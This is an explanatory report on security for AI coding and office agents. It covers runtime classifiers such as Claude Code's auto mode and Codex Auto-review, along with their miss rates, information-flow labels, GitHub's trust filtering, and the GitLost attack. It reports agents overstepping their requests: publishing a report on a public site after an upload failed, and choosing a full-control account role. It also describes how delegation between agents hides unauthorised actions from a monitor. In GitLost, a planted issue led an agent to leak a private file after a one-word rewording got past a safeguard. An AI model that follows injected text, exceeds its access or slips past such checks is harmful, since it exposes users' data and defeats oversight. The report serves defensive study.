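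Anthropic has published figures for a similar judge in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those inside the current project without review. Other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes all tool outputs and any text the agent wrote outside those calls. A quick first pass gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons through any action the first one flagged.

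The classifier follows a written policy with more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of which systems count as the user's own. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's messages cover it. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in a person.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. This reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. It does not review actions inside the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use,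 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

### Keeping the judge away from what the agent read

Google and Anthropic withhold outside content from the classifier because text that fools the agent might fool the classifier too. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees passwords going to an outside address that the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the call.

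Anthropic similarly removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input, because an agent can write a persuasive case for what it is about to do. In Anthropic's tests, showing the classifier the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

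The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the details of an action came from. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. For the supplier's payment, the classifier would have the employee's request to pay the invoice and the transfer to a certain account, but no record of whether the account number came from the March email, came from the company's records or was made up. If it approves the transfer, it may be approving the thief's account, but blocking every account number that the employee did not type herself would stop honest payments too. The classifier has less information about the number's source than FIDES, which at least has the email's label.

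This matters for tasks that *ARGUS* (2026) calls context-dependent, where the correct next action depends on what the agent has read along the way. The paper writes this as aₜ = π(q, Cₜ), where q is the request and Cₜ is everything read before step t. A judge that sees only q and the proposed action can rule out actions that make no sense for the request, but it has little basis for telling the correct action from the attacker's preferred one when both fit.

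Anthropic has since given its classifier more facts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The system now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a serious leak depending on where the code goes. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives details of what would be lost. Software can look up facts like these without showing the classifier a web page or an email.

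A classifier can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent delegates to another. The main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything looks authorised to a classifier watching the second agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues' team of agents failed in much the same way. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while it can still compare the task with the user's message, and again when the results come back.

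### How often the deployed judges are wrong

A false alarm is a harmless action that the judge blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows. The developers measured these on different material:

| Judge | Test material | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, launch version | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code, launch version | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | | 17% |
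| Claude Code, launch version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, hardened version | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | | 0.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite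 the project's shared history. The fast first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls.

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers injections that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files. When Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%, although they judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

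Results were far worse on requests chosen to be ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code four kinds of maintenance job, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job, and varied how precisely the user described the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those the user had not authorised and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. Another Claude model decided which actions counted as authorised, with some checking by people, so part of the gap may come from disagreement about what the user meant. Still, the test concentrated on unclear consent, where Anthropic had found most of its own misses.

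Anthropic compared auto mode with people before making it the default in August 2026. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one routine request for approval with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, so they may not read them closely either.

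Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge works, because the average success rate against these models was only 0.09% even without auto mode. The comparison with Codex is more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although Auto-review also restores the sandbox. Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for the year, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a handful of trials that same month.

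### Rules written for one task

A model can also make its judgement before the agent has read anything. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes a fresh set of rules for each request and ordinary software enforces them. The model receives the request, the tool documentation, and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, that context was the user's name, email addresses and email categories, the names of files and folders, and the date and time. The model never receives the body of an email, so an injection there cannot change the rules.

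In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting rules let the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it to delete anything. Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check. Such rules can be crude, since the software would refuse a good reply with a different subject line.

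Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion. A fixed rule against changing anything stopped every task. They also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to a certain employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This test used only one planted email, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how secure the system is.

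The main weakness is that the model has to write the rules without knowing what the agent will find. Tsai and Bagdasarian mention a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, for which nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. For the supplier's invoice, a developer could include the company's supplier records in the trusted context so that the rules could limit the payment to the account on file. This would prevent payment to the thief, but it would also block payment to a supplier that really had changed banks until someone updated the records.

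*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that because Conseca checks actions one at a time, an agent under an attacker's influence could work out what the rules allow and reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each pass. The paper also criticizes the design for assuming that the model writing the rules is safe.

### A judge that can be wrong

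All these designs rely on a model at some point, and a model can make mistakes or be deceived. A judge that misses 7% of attacks cannot offer the kind of guarantee FIDES does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit that better models cannot remove. If a genuine email about new bank details and a fraudulent one look exactly the same to the agent, even after every check it can run, then it must pay with the same probability p in both cases, whatever its policy. It carries out the fraud with probability p and blocks the honest payment with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1. A rule that always blocks prevents every such fraud but also stops every such honest payment. The agent can tell the cases apart only with new evidence. The proof does not establish how often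 such pairs occur.

Supporters of judging reply that a judge catches harm that no label would. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode stopped both actions. Anthropic does not describe either as an attack, and if the context held nothing untrusted, the trusted action policy would have allowed both.

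They also expect judges to improve as models do, and some evidence supports this. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising risk and what the user intended. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents on email threads that combined a request the user had authorised with one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 never carried it out, while GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases.

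Security training doesn't always help, though. In the experiment with paired emails, a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had trained to resist injections sent unwanted replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. These tests also concern what a user has permitted, not whether a model can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

The developers of these systems want people, as well as the judge, involved in the most serious actions. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Chrome's agent is meant to pause before a purchase or payment and ask the user to confirm it or complete the last step.

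## The case for recording origin early and deciding late

If the supplier reports a break-in at its mailbox, a label of "trusted" on its March email becomes wrong, but a record that the email came from the supplier's usual address stays true whatever happens later.

A third position therefore treats origin and permission separately. Software records where an item came from when it arrives, and a policy determines what that origin permits when the agent is about to act. This keeps the early record and fixed rules of the labelling view, but accepts the argument for judging late that permission depends on the particular action and on what has happened since the item arrived. The decision doesn't require a model, although some designs use one to estimate which inputs influenced an action.

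The record can also be incomplete at first. *APPA* gives data from unlabelled tools a partial label, which records the restrictions established so far and which sources are still unclassified. Classifying those sources later can allow more calls, but it never blocks a call that would have passed the check with the partial label.

### A message to a Teams channel

Microsoft has published a policy for agents that post messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. In the example, an agent wants to tell a channel that the company will announce a new model on Friday. The call as a whole has an untrusted label, which reflects the context in which the model chose to make it. The text of the message has a label of its own, which is trusted and lists two people who may read it. The policy then works through these steps:

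1. If the context is trusted, the software allows the call, whoever is in the channel.
2. Otherwise, it asks Teams for the channel's current members and removes the permitted readers from that list.
3. If the list is now empty, the software allows the call.
4. If anyone is left, it asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access.

Step 1 uses the reasoning behind trusted action, which is that no attacker can have prompted a call from a clean context. The other steps apply permitted flow and look up the recipients at the last moment. The context in the example is untrusted, so the outcome depends on who belongs to the channel. If only the two permitted readers do, the message is sent. If a contractor joined that morning, the user has to confirm. A member list saved last week would have missed the contractor.

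The printed policy ends with a refusal step that never runs, because the condition for asking the user already covers every remaining case. The policy therefore never blocks a message by itself, and the user decides every doubtful one.

Only the member list is up to date, though, because the list of permitted readers travels with the label and is just as old. GitHub avoids this problem by leaving the names out. According to *Package ifc*, the documentation for its labelling code, data from a private repository carries only the marker "private". When the data is about to leave, the client software looks up on GitHub who can read the repository now, so a person who lost access yesterday no longer counts as a reader. The marker doesn't identify which repository the data came from, so the client must track that separately.

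A lookup of who can read a message is correct only at the moment it happens, because someone who joins the Teams channel next week may be able to scroll back and read it.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Even if the system looks up readers, an unrelated newsletter in the context can still block a payment. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labelling a model's output with the join of everything it read may be too conservative. Security researchers use the term "label creep" for the needless spread of restrictive labels. Several designs are meant to reduce it by estimating which inputs the output depended on.

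Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have given the same answer without the untrusted documents. The model first produces an answer y from the full context C. The software then takes C′, the part of the context with a more permissive label, and checks whether

U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ.

U measures how probable the answer y is under the model, given the context, and λ is the largest drop in U the designer will accept. If the condition holds, the software discards y, runs the model again on C′ alone, and gives the new answer the more permissive label.

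Running the model again preserves the guarantee. If the estimate was wrong, the new answer may be worse, but untrusted documents can't have shaped its content because the model received none. An attacker can still add distracting text that stops the label from improving, which blocks legitimate work but doesn't let a forbidden call through.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on Llama-2, now an old model. In 20 agent conversations where the untrusted source was unnecessary, the method improved the label 17 times with the small version of the model and 19 times with the large one. On 647 questions about news articles, it succeeded 57% of the time with the small version and 39% with the large one. In roughly a fifth of the cases where it chose a better label for a news answer, it had dropped an article the answer needed. The method also requires extra model calls, but only a few if there are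 two possible labels.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a screener to pick out the parts of the context that the next step seems to need. It then joins the labels of those parts, masks everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one, runs the agent's model on what remains, and checks any tool call against the policy.

Suppose the screener selects only the company's own records for the supplier's payment. The joined label is trusted, so the software hides the March email and all other untrusted text. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the label becomes untrusted and the payment needs confirmation. If it leaves out something the agent needs, the agent may fail. Neither mistake lets the email influence a call that the software treats as trusted.

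One version of the screener is a language model that receives the context divided into numbered regions. The other is a small neural network trained on attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. For this version, the agent first writes a preliminary message from the full context, and the software uses that message only to compute the scores. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. One injection was in text labelled as trusted, so the system didn't track it. With no attack present, task completion fell by 10% with the model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener, and in the Slack tasks it dropped to 22% and 33% respectively. These figures are pessimistic, because the software skipped every disputed call instead of asking a user. Both versions roughly doubled the time and the amount of text processed.

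In a separate test of 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data, the model screener asked for needless confirmation in 8% of cases, the attention screener in 16%, and a rule that asked about every tool call in 30%.

### Dropping labels without running the model again

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original output and removes the labels of inputs that don't seem to have influenced it. This takes a fraction of a second per call, but it makes the guarantee statistical. If the estimate is wrong, a call that untrusted text influenced can go ahead with a trusted label.

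Sightline also measures attention. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models), a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. They also prove that weak attention doesn't rule out influence, and a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use. So they train a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which inputs the output used. They use further examples to set its threshold so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of real influences.

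They found that simpler signals fail in ways that matter for fraud. One common method removes each input in turn and checks whether the output changes. If a thief sends the new account number in two emails, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. *GIF* (2026) measures how far small changes to an input shift the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. These shifts become small when the model is almost certain of its answer. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF scored between 63 and 75 at telling used inputs from unused ones, while Sightline scored between 91 and 96. On this scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

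Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on replayed AgentDojo runs by an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, aiming to miss at most 5% of real influences. Sightline removed half of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of the influences. A policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. But 34 calls is a small sample, and the statistical guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who keeps revising an email until its label disappears is searching for the cases Sightline misses, and a low average miss rate does not rule those out.

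There may also be less to gain in ordinary software than in agents. Across 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, only 12% to 14% of the inputs that programs passed to a model had no effect on its output.

### Where each argument came from

A policy can also leave the context tainted and check the origin of each argument in the call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to supply the body of the email, but it should not determine the recipient.

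PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, assigns each tool-call argument a role as either target or content. Untrusted text may supply content, such as message bodies and summaries, but not targets, such as recipients, account numbers, web addresses and file paths. Each value carries a list of its sources from one tool call to the next, so saving an untrusted account number in a note and reading it back doesn't make it trusted. When the researchers switched off this tracking between steps in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%.

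When given the correct origins, PACT made no mistakes in 17 constructed scenarios. On AgentDojo, it had to infer the origins and roles itself. With the three strongest of the five models tested, it stopped every attack and completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Undefended agents completed 46% to 60%.

PACT's inference is a weak point. On 20 real tools, it identified the role correctly 87.1% of the time and the origin 77.4% of the time. Software matches values exactly where it can, and a language model classifies the ambiguous ones. Because PACT uses the stricter label when it is unsure, many of these errors probably block legitimate calls, but an origin wrongly marked as trusted can let an attack through.

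FIDES can also set a ceiling on each argument, but its trusted action policy requires a clean context too. PACT drops that requirement, so it can complete more tasks, but an attacker can exploit the difference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, finds that ignoring influence on a program's choices weakens the guarantee most where data and control are interchangeable. For example, a dishonest supplier could send an email that prompts the agent to pay the same invoice twice. Every argument would pass, because the account number is the one on file and the amount is right. Fan and colleagues say that PACT doesn't cover such attacks.

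### Permission to make the call at all

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, adds a check on the decision to act. Before a tool runs, a gate in ordinary software requires a valid permission for the call itself as well as for its arguments. The permission works only once, so an email can't trigger a second payment after the first has used up the permission that came with the employee's request.

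The gate is also more flexible about arguments. Trusted code can check a value found in untrusted text and release it for use in one named field, which Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release. If an automated software test fails, its log may supply the path of the broken file. The log can't determine which tool to run or fill in the field that records approval, even if it contains the word "approved". The agent may quote untrusted text in a comment, but the quote becomes untrusted input again if another program later acts on it. For material that a program will execute, such as a code change, the gate authorises the exact effect and rejects the call if anything changes afterwards. It also rejects any value whose origin is unknown or out of date.

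In 400 coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised argument, effect or call got through. Of the other tasks, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the gate had no authorisation for the effect. In the remaining 35, the gate authorised an action that didn't solve the task. Another 720 runs on AgentDojo produced 199 safe completions, but that total pools six test conditions and doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

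Santos-Grueiro also built 20 attacks to test the parts of the design. A simplified check on the origin and role of each argument stopped 12, and the full gate stopped all 20. The attacks target gaps the design is meant to close, so they show that checking arguments alone isn't enough but not how common such attacks are.

### Origin as a type

A programming language can enforce the same rule. In Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), *Language-Based Agent Control*, the agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, whose types restrict what a program may do. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks the rules.

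One example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may only use entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of the type "Trusted Bib", and the agent can get such a value only by fetching it from DBLP. It can sort and filter the entries freely. A program that writes an invented entry straight to the file fails the type check, because it isn't allowed to use the general file-writing function. If the agent calls another agent, the second one works under the same restrictions or tighter ones.

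Zhou and colleagues report that the approach completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent write another program after seeing a result. For payments, a company could require a "trusted account" type that only a lookup in its supplier records can produce. The type would guarantee that the account number came from those records, but the agent could still pick the wrong supplier's entry.

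### The supplier's payment, argument by argument

The accounts team could write a policy along these lines:

| Part of the payment | Permitted source | Effect of the March email |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The company's supplier records | Cannot supply it |
| Amount | The invoice, after software has matched it to the purchase order | Cannot change it |
| Reference text | Any source | May supply it |
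| Decision to pay | The employee's request, once | Cannot trigger another payment |

If the agent reads the March email and then takes the old account number from the supplier records, the payment can go ahead, whereas the strict label rule would have blocked it. If the agent takes the new number from the email, the policy stops the payment, and the warning can identify which argument failed and where it came from, which is more useful to the employee than a general notice that the context contains untrusted text.

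A typed release wouldn't help with the new number. Trusted code can confirm that the number has the right format, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. Even if the change is genuine, an employee has to confirm it and get the records updated. Paying the old account in the meantime may also be a mistake, since the supplier may have closed it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the combination

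Recorded origins could give runtime judges information they lack. Software could give a classifier like the one in Claude Code a label showing whether an account number came from an email or from the company's records, without including any of the email's text. The classifier would still sometimes be wrong, but the thief's wording couldn't reach it through the label.

The combination also still requires someone to write policies that set out which arguments are sensitive, what may supply them and which facts to look up. Santos-Grueiro audited policies covering 24 types of action and 149 fields, and found 18 faults in the first version, nine of them severe. Some of the faults allowed a natural-language statement to count as approval, and others were failures to account for text that could change what a program did. The final version fixed them, but a company writing its own policies could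 easily make similar mistakes.

How much the runtime judge's errors weaken the combination depends on what the model's estimate controls. In the systems of Siddiqui and Zhong, a bad estimate leads to unfinished tasks or extra confirmations, because the model produces its final output without the text whose label the software dropped. In Sightline, and where PACT uses a model to infer origins, a bad estimate can let an attack through. So a company that wants a firm guarantee should use a model's estimate only to decide what to withhold from the agent, and accept the extra processing.

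None of these designs can detect a false statement whose recorded origin is trusted. Suppose a clerk read the thief's email in March and typed the new account number into the supplier records. In June the number comes from a permitted source, the employee has asked for the payment, and every check passes. The policy could catch the fraud only if the entry in the records still listed the March email as its source.

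## How GitHub labels issues, comments and code for agents

GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, already records much of what a policy based on origins needs. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository to report a bug, or propose a change to the code in a pull request. The people who run the project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge the change into the main version. GitHub records who wrote each item, how that person relates to the project, and whether a maintainer accepted the contribution, and an attacker can't alter these records by rewording the text.

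In 2026 GitHub turned these records into trust labels in two products. One attaches labels to the results that agents receive and leaves enforcement to other software. The other removes low-trust items before they reach the model. The two products often label the same item differently.

### Labels on tool results

The GitHub MCP Server gives agents tools for reading and changing repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to GitHub's *ifc* (2026), the server added its first labels for issues, files and searches in version 1.0.5, released on 18 May 2026. Each label has an integrity value, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality value, public or private.

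By version 1.3.0 the labels covered most of what an agent can read, and GitHub gives a reason for each integrity value:

| Result | Integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in any repository | Untrusted | An attacker may control the text |
| Files and commits in a public repository | Untrusted | Outsiders can contribute through pull requests |
| Files and commits in a private repository | Trusted | Only collaborators can add them |
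| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted | They repeat text from proposed changes and downloaded software |
| Releases, branches and tags | Trusted | Only people with write access can create them |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | They quote the offending code |

Confidentiality labels mostly follow the repository's visibility. However, the list of collaborators is labelled private even when the repository is public, because only people with write access can see it. A list of releases is also labelled private if it includes an unpublished draft. GitHub (2026) released version 1.4.0 on 17 June and has released other versions since, so individual labels may have changed.

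### One label for a whole search

An agent can search for issues across many repositories at once. If 29 results come from public repositories and one comes from a private repository, the server labels the entire set private.

GitHub justifies the single label by pointing out that the result reaches the agent as one block of text. Once the 30 issues are in the context, the model can combine text from any of them, and the enforcement software makes one decision about whether the resulting text may leave. The label therefore has to be safe for all 30. If each issue had its own label, the software might release one marked "public" after the model had mixed in text from the private one. Separate labels would be useful only if the software could split the result and send its parts to different places.

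This is the same join that FIDES uses for readers, although GitHub's code orders the labels in reverse and calls the operation a meet. Public repositories don't narrow the set of readers, because anyone can read them.

The developer gokhanarkan (2026) first got this rule backwards in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, proposing that a result should be public if any matched repository was public. A single public match would have marked private issues as safe to publish. The tests passed because they checked for the same wrong answer, and an automated review by GitHub's Copilot raised three other problems but missed this one. A colleague pointed out that a reader needs access to every private repository in the result, and the developer reversed the rule before merging the change.

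A companion change labelled all repository search results as public, on the grounds that the user could already read every match. But a user's permission to read something doesn't give the user's agent permission to publish it. Version 1.0.5, released days later, used the joined label for repository searches too.

The original design also stored the names of the permitted readers, so a search that matched 30 private repositories needed 60 extra requests to GitHub. The released version avoids this by looking up readers only when data is about to be sent out. In the original design, the server left the label off if a lookup failed. That is safe only if the receiving software treats unlabelled data as private, but Microsoft's Agent Framework treats it as public by default.

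### Removing items before the agent sees them

GitHub's other scheme is part of Agentic Workflows, a product in preview since February 2026 that runs agents automatically, often with nobody watching. A maintainer describes the job in plain English, and GitHub starts the agent whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. A gateway between the agent and its GitHub tools checks every item in a tool's result, removes and logs those below a minimum integrity level, and passes on the rest.

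*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a component called a guard, which contains the knowledge about GitHub, such as what it means to be a collaborator, and converts it into tags. A small, general program then compares sets of tags without any information about their meaning. To add another source, such as the project tracker Jira, developers would write a new guard and leave the comparing program unchanged.

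The levels run from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; everything in a private repository; pull requests from inside a public repository; items by trusted bots |
| unapproved | Items by outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
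| none | Everything else, including items by users with no history in the project |
| blocked | Items by accounts on a block list |

An item's base level depends on its author's relationship to the project, whether a maintainer has merged it, and whether the repository is private. A minimum level of "approved" lets through items at the "approved" and "merged" levels.

According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March, version 0.60.0 set the default minimum integrity level to "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private ones. So in a private repository, the filter removes nothing by integrity level unless a maintainer turns it on.

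Before the agent starts, a workflow can run setup steps that fetch data from GitHub. This data passes through a simpler filter that applies the minimum level but ignores the maintainers' lists of exceptions. A setup script could therefore fetch an issue that a maintainer had specifically ruled out, and if the script saved the text to a file, the agent might read it.

### Exceptions and their order

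Maintainers can override an item's base level in several ways. They can list accounts as trusted or blocked, or attach an approval label or a refusal label to a single item. (These are ordinary GitHub labels, the short tags such as "bug" that people attach to issues. The gateway uses them to work out the trust label.) GitHub applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the level is blocked.
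2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is max(base, approved).
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is max(base, approved).
5. Otherwise the base level stands.

Here "max" means the higher of the two levels, so trusting the author of a merged pull request doesn't pull it down to "approved". With the minimum set to "approved", the rules work out as follows in five cases:

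| Item | Base | Rule | Result | Reaches the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's issue in a public repository | none | 5 | none | No |
| The same issue with an approval label | none | 4 | approved | Yes |
| The same issue with approval and refusal labels | none | 2 | none | No |
| An issue by a contributor on the trusted list | unapproved | 3 | approved | Yes |
| A merged pull request by an account now on the block list | merged | 1 | blocked | No |

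It makes no difference which label the maintainer added first. The newcomer's issue stays hidden until somebody takes the refusal label off.

A refusal label lowers an item to "none" but no further, so it has no effect in a workflow whose minimum is "none". A maintainer who wants to hide an item from such a workflow has to block the item's author.

An optional feature lets maintainers raise an item to "approved" with a thumbs-up or a heart, and lower it with a thumbs-down or a confused face. By default, only reactions from people at "approved" or above count. Maintainers can endorse an item quickly this way, but they can also easily do it by accident, for example by giving a bug report a thumbs-up because they agree with it, without having checked it for instructions aimed at an agent. GitHub Next ranks a disapproving reaction above every kind of promotion, but its list of rules doesn't include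 refusal labels. GitHub's five rules don't include reactions, so neither list covers an issue with both a refusal label and a maintainer's heart.

### The same item under both schemes

Set side by side, the two products give these results:

| Item | Tool server | Integrity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code in a public repository | Untrusted | merged, the top level |
| Merged code in a private repository | Trusted | merged |
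| An issue in a private repository | Untrusted | approved |
| The owner's own issue in a public repository | Untrusted | approved |
| A newcomer's issue in a public repository | Untrusted | none |

The tool server labels code in a public repository untrusted because an outsider may have written it, while the filter ranks the same code highest because a maintainer accepted it. Both reasons are factually correct. The schemes differ in how much weight they give a merge, which is a policy choice.

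A maintainer who merges a change has probably looked for bugs but may not have noticed a comment written for AI agents. Yet if merged code isn't treated as trusted, an agent working on a public project can't rely on the project's own code. Similarly, only people with access can open issues in a private repository, but they may paste in text from elsewhere. If an employee copied the supplier's March email into a private issue to ask a colleague about it, the filter would rate the thief's words "approved".

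The labels also have different effects. The filter hides items that fail it from the agent, whereas the tool server leaves untrusted items readable, and its label can only restrict what the agent does next. The tool server can therefore label every issue untrusted with little downside, but if the filter rejected every issue, an agent that sorts issues would have nothing to sort.

So a developer who connects the two products can't assume that "approved" or "merged" in one means "trusted" in the other. For an agent that reviews code, GitHub Next recommends a minimum of "merged", so that the agent reads only accepted work. Under the tool server's labels, the same agent's context would become tainted as soon as it opened a file in a public repository. A trusted action policy like the one in FIDES would then stop it from changing anything without a person's approval. A company has to decide what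 "trusted" should permit before it can say which label is right. It should also keep the underlying facts so that it can recompute the labels if it changes that decision.

### GitLost

In early July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that it named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow that ran whenever an issue was assigned to someone. It read the issue, posted a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma used an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive. Its requests included one for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted the text in a public comment.

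Noma attacked its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), and the file was only a short README, the introductory page of a project. The researchers had also supplied the access. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories only if someone gives it a personal access token, a credential a user creates by hand. Several developers objected on the demonstration's page that this made the leak the researchers' fault. mcp.directory's *GitLost* accepts that the researchers configured the token broadly, but argues that some real organisations have probably done the same because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. That seems likely, though *GitLost* gives no figures.

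A safeguard refused the request at first, but Noma got past it by adding a single linking word. Expert Insights says the safeguard was Copilot's built-in guardrails, while mcp.directory says it was a separate GitHub check that scans an agent's proposed output for threats. The configuration that mcp.directory reproduces lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model. In both accounts, the safeguard depended on how the request was worded, which is the weakness that labels are meant to avoid.

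**Was the integrity filter on?** The workflow's settings, as mcp.directory reproduces them, don't mention a minimum integrity level. The compiled version includes the filter, with a variable for the level that the software fills in at run time. The default in a public repository is "approved". With that default, the gateway should have removed a stranger's issue, which would have had the level "none".

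But the agent read the issue, perhaps because Noma opened it from the account that owned the repository, which would have made it "approved", or because the variable had a lower value. Expert Insights reports that Noma's researchers posted the issue, and mcp.directory adds that they assigned it themselves to start the workflow. Neither source identifies the GitHub account they used or its relationship to the repository. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent with broad access will leak private data if such an issue reaches it, but much weaker evidence that a stranger's issue would get through the default filter.

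Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from the news site The Register and had not added Noma's proposed warning about credentials shared between repositories to its documentation. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by the security vendor kiteworks, reports that GitHub later updated its documentation. Neither account mentions a change to the code.

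### What labels could have stopped

The default minimum keeps strangers' issues away from a workflow, which works if the workflow only serves the maintainers but not if it has to answer the public. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 20 April describes one of the company's own agents, which is meant to sort every new issue. In one run, the agent skipped an issue because the filter had removed it before the agent could read even the title.

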